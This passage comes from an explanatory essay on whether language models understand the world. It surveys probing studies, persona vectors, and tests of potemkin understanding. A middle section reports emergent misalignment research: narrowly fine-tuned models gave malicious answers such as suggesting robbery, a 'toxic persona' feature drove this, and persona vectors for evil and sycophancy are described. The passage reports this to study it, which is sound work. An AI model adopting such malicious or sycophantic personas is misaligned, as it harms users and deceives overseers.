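Keeping track of a board or a hidden source is different from learning a general principle. The best-understood example of a network learning such a principle is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock.

Addition on a 12-hour clock has 144 possible problems, such as 9 + 5 = 2. A network trained on some of them can memorise those answers and still fail on the rest. Researchers examined the internal workings of networks that had "grokked" the task, meaning that they also solved the unseen problems, and found that these networks represented the numbers as rotations.

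On a clock face, each hour is 30 degrees, so nine is a rotation of 270 degrees and five is a rotation of 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, so the hand points to 2. Wrapping around needs no separate rule, because a full turn brings the hand back to where it started.

A network can store an angle as two numbers, its cosine and its sine. Nine becomes (0, −1) and five becomes (−0.87, 0.5). Two school formulas then combine them:

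cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b = 0 + 0.5 = 0.5

sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b = 0.87 + 0 = 0.87

This is the point at 60 degrees. To choose an answer, the network can score each hour by the cosine of the angle between it and that point. Two o'clock scores 1, but one o'clock and three o'clock score 0.87, so a little noise could produce the wrong answer. A second rotation that moves 150 degrees for each hour also gives two o'clock 1, but it gives its neighbours −0.87. Adding the two scores gives two o'clock 2 and every other hour at most 1.

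The rotations work for all 144 sums, including those missing from the training data. This is good evidence of a general method, because it explains how the network gets its answers instead of only showing that the answers are readable somewhere inside. It also shows why probing can be difficult. Few people would think of adding whole numbers with sines and cosines, so a researcher who looked only for the steps taught at school would have found nothing. But addition, unlike most subjects that people write about, has a short, exact rule to discover.

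### From a correlation to a cause

Researchers can't compare a full-sized language model's activations with a complete list of facts, so they have to gather evidence for one feature at a time. Beckmann and Queloz use the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to show how that evidence gets stronger.

Anthropic's researchers first found that the feature correlated with many ways of referring to the Golden Gate Bridge, including indirect phrases such as "the colored bridge in SF". They then checked what else activated it, to rule out a feature for bridges or landmarks in general. Similar bridges and other sights in San Francisco activated it weakly, and only the Golden Gate Bridge produced its highest values.

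Even a specific correlation isn't surprising, because any network that compresses text efficiently will contain quantities that vary with the things the text is about. The network may not use a given quantity as a representation of anything. The last step was therefore the steering experiment described earlier, in which Claude also turned conversations on any topic back to the bridge.

Steering showed that the feature can make Claude talk about the bridge, but not that it explains Claude's correct answers. A better test would be to switch the feature off and ask Claude for the name of the orange bridge in San Francisco. If Claude still answered correctly, it would have to be getting the name some other way.

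### Improbable and impossible events

In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) investigated whether language models represent the differences between probable, improbable, impossible and nonsensical events. For example, someone can chill a drink using ice, or less probably using snow, but not using fire, and chilling a drink "using yesterday" makes no sense.

The researchers took pairs of sentences from different categories, subtracted one sentence's activations from the other's, and averaged the differences to get one direction for each pair of categories. To classify two new sentences, they checked which one's activations lay further along the direction. For comparison, they also classified the sentences by the probability the model assigned to their words.

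In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions separated every pair of categories at least as well as word probabilities did, and sometimes much better. Word probabilities were misleading when a nonsensical sentence used related words. "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" makes no sense but sounds more natural than "The scientific research was funded by the traveler", which describes something possible. The directions reliably told such sentences apart. They also worked on kinds of impossibility that had not been used to make them, such as a person being born with two wings. According to Neuroscience News' *How AI “Brain States” Decode Reality*, their accuracy was about 85% even for improbable and impossible events, the hardest pair to separate, compared with 50% for guessing.

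The directions also reflected people's uncertainty. In one test, Lepori and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to people's judgments and used it to predict judgments of a sentence it hadn't seen. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B, a Google model:

| Someone is about to stay awake for… | People who called it possible | Prediction from the directions | Prediction from word probabilities |
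|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

A model trained only on text, much of it fiction, can therefore sort events in roughly the way people do. It is less clear what the directions represent. The direction that separated improbable from impossible events also varied with how grammatical a sentence was and how easy it was to imagine. A model could also represent chilling a drink with fire as impossible without representing anything about heat.

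The evidence that models use these directions is preliminary. When the researchers steered Gemma-2-2B toward the impossible, its continuations of "Someone fed the child with a" changed from "spoon" to "video game" and "snake". But when they steered a small Llama model toward nonsense, it continued "Someone hit the ball with a" with "hammer" and "bat", which are both sensible.

### Legal turns and an impossible map

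The best-known evidence against world models in trained networks comes from a study of taxi rides, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). In it, Vafa, Chen and colleagues first argue that making legal moves is weak evidence of a world model. They imagine a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

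A better test examines longer continuations. Two routes that end at the same intersection should allow exactly the same continuations, and two that end at different intersections should allow at least some different ones. A program that picked Connect Four columns at random would fail the equivalent test, because it would never distinguish a column with one free space from a column with 500.

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi rides through Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections in their data. Given a start, a destination and the turns so far, the networks predicted the next turn. Nearly 100% of their turns were legal, they usually found the shortest route, and their activations seemed to encode the taxi's current location. But they did badly on tests that covered more than the next turn. When the researchers reconstructed a street map from the networks' routes,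 it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. The networks also got lost when the researchers forced them to take detours. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were very far from having recovered the real map.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, came to a different conclusion after looking inside the most accurate of these networks, which Vafa and colleagues had trained on random walks through the city. They could identify the current intersection from the activations at one layer with at least 90% accuracy for nearly all intersections. When they edited the activations to place the taxi next to its destination, the network could make the turn needed to reach it.

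They also tested whether the network represented the streets. They inserted the feature for one intersection, gave the network a turn, and recorded which other intersection's feature grew most. The correct intersection's feature grew most for 77% of streets and was among the top five for 93%.

Beckmann and colleagues instead attribute the impossible map to the network sometimes losing track of the taxi's position. The features for more than 4,500 intersections have to share a small part of the activations, so they overlap. The feature for the true position is usually the strongest, but if it weakens while the background noise grows, the feature for another intersection can become stronger. The network may then make a turn that is legal at that intersection but not where the taxi is.

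This happens most when a ride has already been long and the destination is still far away. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test used to reconstruct the map. When Beckmann and colleagues removed the noise, the probability of illegal turns fell sharply, by 80% in one common type of failure.

Many of these mistakes do no harm, because the network forms similar representations of intersections that have the same legal turns. If it confuses two of them, its next turn will still be legal. Beckmann and colleagues note that Vafa and others found a similar tendency in sequence models in 2025. One would expect this from next-token training, which penalises confusing two places only when the confusion changes what comes next.

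The new analysis also casts doubt on the test that looked further ahead. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that led to the same intersection. The network represented both routes in every pair as ending at the correct place, although 94 pairs had failed the test. The network had difficulty with the test's long continuations, and when the researchers made them longer, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

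This is a good argument that a network's bad routes don't prove it has no map. But the network still isn't a good navigator, since it made an illegal turn on about a quarter of rides with forced detours. Beckmann and colleagues are also generous in calling the map highly faithful, because nearly one in four streets failed the strictest test. And finding a map in the network trained on random walks doesn't show that the networks trained on shortest routes have one.

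Part of the disagreement is about what a world model is for. Representing the streets and using that representation to choose turns counts towards understanding on a model-based account. On an ability-based account, a driver who has a map but gets lost after a few detours doesn't understand the city very well.

### Extracting the rules of a small world

Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, set a harder test by asking whether one can extract rules from a network that are good enough to plan with. They used five simple worlds in which every fact is true or false and every action has exact conditions and effects. In a world of toy blocks, for example, a robot hand can stack block A on block B only if it is holding A and nothing is on top of B. Afterwards the hand is empty and A is on B.

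The networks learned to predict which actions were possible at each point in a sequence. They were trained on 100,000 sequences, most with no more than 50 actions. The training data didn't include the rules or the state of the world between the first and last actions. The task resembles next-token prediction, but the data provided more information than ordinary text does because it marked which actions were impossible.

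Standard transformers classified more than 99% of the training sequences correctly. On new sequences up to four times as long, two standard designs got between 24% and 58% right, depending on the world, with one mistake anywhere in a sequence counting as failure. A transformer with a different attention mechanism got at least 95% right on the same test. This mechanism favours the most recent relevant action, which suits these worlds because whether a block is free depends only on the last action that affected it. Networks with similar training objectives and data can therefore differ greatly in what they learn.

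Núñez-Molina and colleagues then extracted rules from the networks. After each action in a sequence, they used the network to determine which facts were true. If a fact was true at least 95% of the time just before a certain action, they treated it as a condition of that action. They gave the resulting rules to ordinary planning software and had it attempt new problems.

Rules extracted using short sequences solved 98% to 100% of the problems, even when they came from the standard transformers that failed on longer sequences. When the same procedure used long sequences, the rules it extracted from those transformers usually solved none. The networks evidently contained accurate information about the worlds but lost it as the sequences grew longer.

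These results don't show that the transformers could plan, because the researchers extracted the rules and the software did the planning. Taking a majority over thousands of cases also removes mistakes that the network would make in any single case. Because the network doesn't do these steps itself, any understanding would, by Freeborn's standard, belong to the whole arrangement.

### What a successful probe leaves open

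A successful probe and a working edit don't establish how a network produced any particular answer. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of an Othello game, the network often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where its representation of the board was complete. With few empty squares left, it may be able to find legal moves by a simpler method. Editing the board representation still changed the predicted moves correctly in these positions, so the network seems to use both the representation and a shortcut. This fits Freeborn's view that networks tend to rely on many local methods.

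A probe also finds only what the researcher looks for. The taxi network represents the direction of the destination separately from the intersections. When Beckmann and colleagues removed the representation of direction, the network still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations. Someone who had probed only for intersections would have found an excellent map but missed the representation that the network relied on to reach those destinations. Similarly, a complete record of the discs on an Othello board doesn't include which moves are good.

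Finally, a direction that works on one set of examples may represent something narrower than its name suggests. Lepori and colleagues made their direction for nonsense from sentences that used an abstract thing as if it were physical, such as baking a cake inside a sigh. In models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, it did worse than word probabilities on sentences where an object acted like a person, such as "The laptop bought the teacher". These models apparently had no single direction that reliably covered both kinds of nonsense.

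Findings from these networks may not hold in other settings either. The Othello network was trained only on Othello moves, so all of its capacity was available for predicting them. Li and colleagues left open whether a language model whose training text included some Othello games would represent the board in a similar way.

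## Probing for the viewpoint behind a text

Othello moves all come from one board, but ordinary text comes from many people, who disagree and are sometimes wrong. As the example of Anna and Ben showed, a predictor can lower its loss by working out who is writing, even if it can't tell whether that person is right. If training teaches language models to do this, researchers should find representations of the writer's viewpoint inside them, and editing those representations should change what the models write.

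### Authors and roles

Andreas (2022) claimed in *Language Models as Agent Models* that language models, while predicting the next word, sometimes infer rough representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, and of people mentioned in it. Andreas also claimed that these representations influence what the model writes, much as a person's intentions influence what she says. For example, to continue an essay arguing that rutabagas are sentient, a model needs some representation of what else the essay's author would believe.

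Andreas illustrated the claims with a toy encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, A, a third believe a different set, B, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article is a list of ten statements by a single unnamed author. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles, and a linear probe at the fifth token of new articles identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When he set the network's starting state to its average for articles by type-A authors, it wrote like a type-A author 89% of the time.

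The network did not tend to resolve the authors' disagreements. About a third of the articles it generated could only have come from an author who believed both sets. The loss rewards matching that proportion, since a third of the training articles were of this kind.

Andreas also found support in real text. In 2017 Radford and others trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. One unit's activation still predicted with 92% accuracy whether a reviewer's rating was positive or negative, and fixing that unit at a high or low value controlled whether the network wrote favourable or hostile reviews.

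*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) similarly describes a chatbot as a model continuing a script. The model receives the opening, in which a helpful assistant talks to a user, and continues the assistant's part. Unlike an actor who has studied a role, it doesn't commit to one character in advance. The paper compares this to a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot claims to have thought of an object but hasn't chosen one, and only gives answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that fits equally well. In the same way, many characters may fit a conversation so far, and each new reply rules some of them out.

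This resembles a belief state over possible authors, but Shanahan and colleagues describe behaviour and take no position on whether networks represent the characters internally. They add that a model could commit to an object by writing it in a hidden note, which is now easy to do in a reasoning trace.

### A false-belief story

Psychologists test whether children can track another person's belief by telling them stories in which somebody is mistaken. In one, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a blue cupboard, and his mother moves it to a green one while he is out. Suppose a researcher has one probe for the facts of the story and another for Maxi's belief, and after each event applies both to the statement "The chocolate is in the blue cupboard".

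| Event | Probe for the facts | Probe for Maxi's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Maxi puts the chocolate in the blue cupboard | True | True |
| Maxi goes out | True | True |
| His mother moves the chocolate to the green cupboard | False | True |
| Maxi comes back, wanting chocolate | False | True |
| Maxi opens the blue cupboard and finds it empty | False | False |

If the network recorded only where the chocolate is, a probe for Maxi's belief would go wrong as soon as his mother moved it. The network might instead record where Maxi left the chocolate, which matches his belief until he opens the cupboard, so the story needs to include that last event. Another useful check is a version in which Maxi watches his mother through the window, where both probes should change to "false" together.

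Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, ran a similar test on a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. The researchers added a statement about which milk the pitcher contains and probed the model's attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. They probed only at the end of each text, so they didn't track the beliefs from event to event.

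Many heads carried information about the facts. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at predicting Noor's belief, but probes on some heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate. Those probes can't simply have been detecting the facts, because the facts match Noor's belief in only two of the four combinations of story and statement.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this result to Maxi and describes it as a distinction between self and other, treating the facts of the story as the model's own belief. That goes further than the evidence, because a model could keep track of what is true in a story without having a view of its own.

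Before steering, Mistral correctly answered 95% of questions about a character's belief when the character had seen the change, but only 33% when the character had missed it. It apparently had some information about the character's belief but usually answered with the facts. Steering toward the character's belief alone made almost no difference. Zhu and colleagues then steered the model toward representing a statement as true for the character but false in fact. Accuracy on false beliefs rose to 66%, while steering in random directions had no effect.

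This is evidence that the model can use the representation, though steering also biased it toward the false answer, and accuracy on true beliefs fell to 85%. Mistral still improved overall, getting both versions of a story right 58% of the time instead of 31%. In DeepSeek-7B, steering raised accuracy on false beliefs from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories with both versions right barely changed, from 37% to 38%, because steering mostly replaced errors on false beliefs with errors on true ones.

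Both models had already been fine-tuned, so these probes can't show what pretraining contributed. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) provides behavioural evidence that pretraining contributes something. In the Olmo 2 family, larger models were more accurate on false-belief stories at the end of the main pretraining stage than smaller ones.

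### Truth as a property of the speaker

Inferring who is speaking might also help a model separate truth from falsehood, even when its training text includes both health agencies and conspiracy sites and nobody has labelled either as reliable. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose that truthful authors resemble one another in style and in the facts they accept. A model can therefore learn a truthful persona, meaning a cluster of similar authors, and write what they would write.

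Alpaca, a fine-tuned model, was given questions that often attract false answers. A probe that saw only the model's activations for the question could predict, better than chance, whether the model's answer would be true. But the probe's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that counts both false positives and false negatives, was only about 65%.

Fine-tuning gave stronger evidence. After training on true answers to some of the questions, Alpaca answered 74% of the others truthfully, up from 39%, although the topics were unrelated. Training on false answers reduced the figure to 10%, and training on ordinary trivia didn't raise it. But on a separate collection of common misconceptions, training on true answers improved the score only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error. Joshi and colleagues point out that "no" is often the right answer on the first test, so some of the larger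 improvement may come from habits that suit that test.

They then built an artificial world in which named agents wrote equations with invented operators. Each operator had two readings. One operator might mean either addition or subtraction, for example, so applying it to 3 and 2 would give 5 or 1. The researchers picked one reading of each operator at random and called it true. In one version of the data, some agents nearly always used the true readings and others nearly always used the false ones.

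If an agent had been truthful about three operators, a network trained on this version tended to give the true answer for that agent on the fourth, although it had never seen the agent use it. In another version, the agents who used all four operators were each truthful about a different mix of them. The network then tended to give the false answer on the fourth operator even for an agent who had been truthful about the other three, because the most similar agent in the training data used the false reading of the fourth.

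The network had learned which agents belong to the same group. It can't have discovered which readings were true, because the researchers chose those at random. A truthful persona of this kind is only as accurate as the group it represents, so it will repeat any mistake the group shares.

Joshi and colleagues also probed the network just before it gave its answer. For every agent tested, the probes recovered the true answer at least 92% of the time and the false one at least 79%. Probes for the answer to an unrelated operation were correct only about 46% and 25% of the time, respectively. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the network computes both answers and outputs the one that fits the agent. This is plausible, but they didn't edit either stored answer to see whether the output changed.

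### Personas as directions

A person's belief about a cupboard can change in a sentence, whereas traits such as cruelty tend to last. In 2025 researchers began to describe such traits with persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations. To find one, they prompt a model to show a trait and then to show its opposite, discard the responses that fail to do so, and calculate

persona vector = average activations with the trait − average activations with its opposite

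Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) report in *The Persona Selection Model* that the original work found vectors for evil, sycophancy (flattering agreement) and a tendency to make things up. Adding one of these vectors to the activations produced the corresponding trait. Prompts and fine-tuning that changed a trait also shifted the activations along its vector.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for these vectors in 17 pretraining checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Base models don't reliably follow instructions to play a part, so they described a character called Alex who wants to cause harm, and had the model continue a story in which he finds his neighbour's wallet. Usable vectors appeared after only 0.22% of training, and vectors from early checkpoints still changed the behaviour of the finished chatbot. Vectors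 taken from stories about Alex also affect the assistant's answers, which is good evidence that the model represents Alex and the assistant in similar ways.

The early directions still differed from those at the end of pretraining, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3, where 1 would mean the same direction. The evil vector reached its full effect early, while the humour vector was barely effective by the end of pretraining. Of the later stages, preference tuning suppressed evil and sycophancy the most.

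Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped 275 roles in three fine-tuned models. The main direction along which the roles differed ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to reviewers and consultants, and the default assistant was close to the consultants. Steering the models away from the consultant end made them more likely to claim to be someone else. The main directions were nearly identical in the one base model the researchers tested, although they used text written by its fine-tuned version.

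Marks and colleagues bring such findings together under the persona selection model, which holds that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) offers some support, since it found that probes detect emotion in base models as well as in fine-tuned ones. But Marks and colleagues warn that the evidence may be biased, because if representations that fine-tuning creates from scratch are harder to interpret, researchers will mostly find those that existed before fine-tuning. They are also unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains.

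### When narrow training changes the persona

The clearest evidence that fine-tuning acts on personas is an unexpected result called emergent misalignment. In 2025 Betley and others fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer 6,000 programming requests with insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

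They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model before and after fine-tuning. They steered the 1,000 features whose activity had grown most and found ten that most strongly controlled the malicious answers. The strongest, which they call the toxic persona, is active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions give fewer. Several of the others are active on sarcasm.

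Wang and colleagues propose that pretraining had already produced representations of characters who give bad advice. Fine-tuning on bad car advice could lower the loss by changing only what the model writes about cars. Strengthening the representation of one of these characters also lowers the loss, but it changes the model's answers on everything else the character would talk about.

Their experiments with reinforcement learning support this. Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers also made it broadly misaligned, although the reward was a single number and the model had no malicious examples to copy. The model even mentioned a "bad boy" persona in some of its reasoning traces. According to Marks and colleagues, training on the same insecure code does not cause broad misalignment if the user's prompt explicitly asks for it, presumably because someone who writes bad code on request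 may only be following instructions.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four openly available models (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). After fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice, the models gave misaligned answers to 17% to 35% of test questions. Steering one feature in one of the original models produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, while steering features picked at random from those that had changed almost never did.

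Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. This may be because answers to a user are evidence about the assistant, while the stories are evidence only about their villains. The researchers conclude only that the format or the machine-written phrasing plays an important part.

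Fine-tuning seems to change which personas are prominent without erasing the rest. About 120 examples of secure code were enough to remove nearly all of GPT-4o's misaligned answers. The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the model's state beforehand. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict how aligned a model's answers to particular questions would be after narrow training, using activations from before that training.

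The effects of fine-tuning are more complicated, though, than turning one character up or down. In two of Vetter's models, subtracting the features that most strongly caused misalignment did not reliably remove it. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) measured how much a stated persona affects a model's answers. In Olmo 3, imitation fine-tuning increased this effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but the effect of gender shrank in all three tasks.

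### Having viewpoints and comparing them

These experiments give good reason to think that language models can represent more than one viewpoint, but none of the experiments shows a model comparing viewpoints. To compare Maxi's belief with the facts, a model would have to use both to reach a further conclusion, such as that Maxi is mistaken.

The closest result comes from another probe that Zhu and colleagues trained, which sorts cases into four classes by whether a statement is true from the character's point of view and whether it is actually true. They take its success to mean that some attention heads encode how the two beliefs are related, including whether they agree.

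A head could pass this test by storing the two beliefs separately. If one direction represents Noor's belief and another represents the facts, the four classes lie at the corners of a square, and a linear probe can pick out each corner. The probe, rather than the model, would then be combining the beliefs. In addition, Noor's belief agrees with the facts exactly when she sees the swap, and the story states whether she does. A head could therefore carry information about agreement without comparing her belief with the facts.

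The arithmetic network has two answers available, and the agent's name determines which one it outputs. The loss doesn't reward the network for checking one against the other, because each example ends with the answer. Persona vectors don't show comparison either, since steering with one strengthens a single trait.

Marks and colleagues give an example of conflicting tendencies in a single model. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it confirmed the sum in its reasoning trace, began its answer by saying the sum was incorrect, and only then corrected itself. The researchers guess that the model represented the Assistant both as knowledgeable and as inclined to answer "no" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic.

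Researchers could test more directly whether a model compares Maxi's belief with the chocolate's actual location by asking it whether Maxi is mistaken and then editing its internal representations of the belief and the location. If the answer depends on this comparison, changing either representation alone should reverse it, and changing both should leave it unchanged.

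## Behavioural tests of understanding

Most claims about what models understand rest on questions such as whether Maxi is mistaken, which a researcher can ask without access to the model's activations. But a good answer may be weaker evidence of understanding from a model than from a student, as GPT-4's bar exam result illustrated. How much weaker depends on whether a model can pass the test in ways a person can't.

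### The assumption behind an exam

If a teacher asks a pupil how many syllables each line of a haiku has, and she answers five, seven and five, the teacher can expect her to recognise a haiku. A pupil who thought the middle line had eight syllables would have said so. The question works as a test because people misunderstand haiku in only a few ways, each of which leads to a wrong answer.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, state this assumption formally. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that assigns 1 to every string it counts as a valid use of the concept and 0 to every other relevant string. The correct interpretation is f*. A keystone set S is a minimal set of questions such that, for every interpretation f that a person might hold,

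if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A person who answers all the keystone questions correctly must have understood the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers them all correctly but its interpretation differs from the correct one, f*, on other questions. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

| Interpretation of "haiku" | Syllables in the middle line | Is a 5-7-5 poem a haiku? | Is a 5-8-5 poem a haiku? |
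|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7 | Yes | No |
| A mistake a person might make | 8 | No | Yes |
| Potemkin understanding | 7 | Yes | Yes |

The question about syllables exposes the person's mistake but not the potemkin. Mancoridis and colleagues prove that a keystone set is a valid test for models if models can misinterpret a concept only in the ways people can. The test would also be valid under the weaker condition that any misunderstandings people don't share lead to wrong answers on it. Even if neither condition holds, a model that gets 95% on one sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another sample from the same source, but the score doesn't support a prediction about other uses of the concept.

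Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures the property it is supposed to measure. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) recommends an account by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, in which a capability is partly defined by its relations to other capabilities. For example, people expect a good reasoner to handle both mathematical problems and complicated legal cases. If models' scores on the two were unrelated, a high score on one would be poor evidence of reasoning in general.

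An older test shows how the assumption can fail. Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* describes a story in which a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" removed, where "it" means the tree. If the last word is changed to "repaired", "it" means the roof. The test's designers thought only common sense could determine what "it" meant, but the sentences contained statistical clues. A model could choose the tree just because people often write about removing trees.

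### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, for potemkins using 32 concepts: twelve literary techniques such as slant rhyme, nine concepts from game theory, and eleven psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. They used a correct definition as the keystone, and 94.2% of the models' definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined.

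In the classification task, a model judged whether an example was an instance of the concept. The examples included poems from recent competitions, games written by economics PhD students, and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. In the generation task, the model wrote an instance that met extra conditions, such as being about friendship and including the word "gravity". In the editing task, it might fill in a missing section of a haiku or write a line of dialogue that would remove a bias from a Reddit post.

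These are the shares of wrong answers for five of the models, counting only concepts that the model had defined correctly:

| Model | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven models | 28% | 40% | 40% |

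Mancoridis and colleagues report 0.55 for classification overall because they double the error rate on that task so that guessing scores 1. They don't double the generation and editing figures, so the models got 40% of those tasks wrong. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, complains that the doubling makes the numbers look bigger, but it mistakenly halves all three columns to correct for it.

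The post's main objection, which is more serious, is that students also memorise definitions they can't apply. A correct definition may therefore not be a keystone even for people, and the paper has no human scores to compare with the models'. Chen and colleagues mention the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term for this kind of mistake, "anthropofabulation", which means judging machines against an idealised picture of human performance.

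Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. In a simulation, they required correct classifications as well as a correct definition, and this only slightly improved the models' performance on ten further questions. They also give examples of mistakes that, in their view, nobody who understood the concept would make. In one, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't rhyme. These examples don't show how often people would fail the same tasks.

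Some of the tasks also test more than the concept. One asked for a three-by-three game with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, sometimes with no payoff repeated. A person who understood Pareto optimality could still lose count. Three psychologists labelled the biases by majority vote, and some of the posts are hard to judge. In one, a young man worries because his girlfriend never lets him see her phone, and it isn't obvious whether he shows "naive cynicism", the assumption that other people have selfish motives.

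The results are good evidence that a correct definition from one of these models was a poor guide to whether it could apply the concept. Without human scores, they don't show that this gap is unique to machines.

### Disagreeing with one's own answers

A person who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will write 5-8-5 poems and accept them as haiku. To test whether models' mistakes were consistent in this way, Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether what it had written was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, compared with 50% for random answers. Two models trained to write reasoning traces, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, each contradicted themselves about 2% of the time.

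A broader version of the test gave different results. The models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded their own answers. To detect models that approved everything, the researchers also had them write and grade slightly wrong answers. The grades differed from the expected ones 31% of the time on average, and 33% for o3-mini.

One of the paper's examples shows why such a disagreement is hard to interpret. Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they are third cousins, but then rejected this answer. The test counts this as a failure to understand, but Claude's mistake was in checking the answer. The mistake would have affected only someone who relied on Claude for that check.

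Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, ran a larger set of such tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement), the models averaged 0.89 when they produced one valid example of a concept and then judged it, but only 0.60 when they listed several examples. GPT-4o, which had contradicted itself more than any other model in 2025, came close to perfect agreement on several of the new tests. A model's consistency evidently depends a good deal on which concepts are tested and how the question is asked.

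Mancoridis and Hitzig also measured how often the models repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. Models that answered more consistently repeated more of these mistakes, even after allowing for their scores on a medical exam. Within a single model, however, the concepts it used most consistently were no more prone to mistakes than the rest.

The pattern may not hold beyond the ten models tested, and a tendency to approve everything could explain some of it. Much of the relationship came from a test of whether a model would accept an answer supported by incomplete reasoning. A model that accepts its own incomplete explanations may also fail to notice that its medical advice omits a warning. A system that understands a concept should therefore be consistent, but a system can also give consistent answers that are wrong.

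*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (Ejaz, Peña and Herbold, 2026) reports the opposite bias. The researchers took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each by deleting a phrase or replacing words with related ones. They expected models to accept the correct definitions, which were probably in the training data, and to miss the subtle changes. Instead, most of the models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two smaller ones) caught most of the false definitions but also rejected many of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 tended to be too lenient, often identifying a problem but accepting the definition anyway.

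A model that rejected every definition would catch all the false ones, so a high score on false definitions means little by itself. Rejecting a definition that the test counts as correct may not always be a mistake. For example, the standard defines a hyperparameter as a variable used to define the structure of a neural network and how it is trained, but an expert could reasonably object that other kinds of model have hyperparameters too. For such items, the test measures agreement with the standard as much as understanding.

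### Likely answers and reversed facts

Tests can also target tasks where next-token prediction should cause errors. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that models would be more accurate when the correct output was likely text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant, such as decoding a simple cipher. If each letter has moved one place forward in the alphabet, "dbu" has to be "cat", however odd the resulting sentence is. GPT-4 decoded a cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words, and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one.

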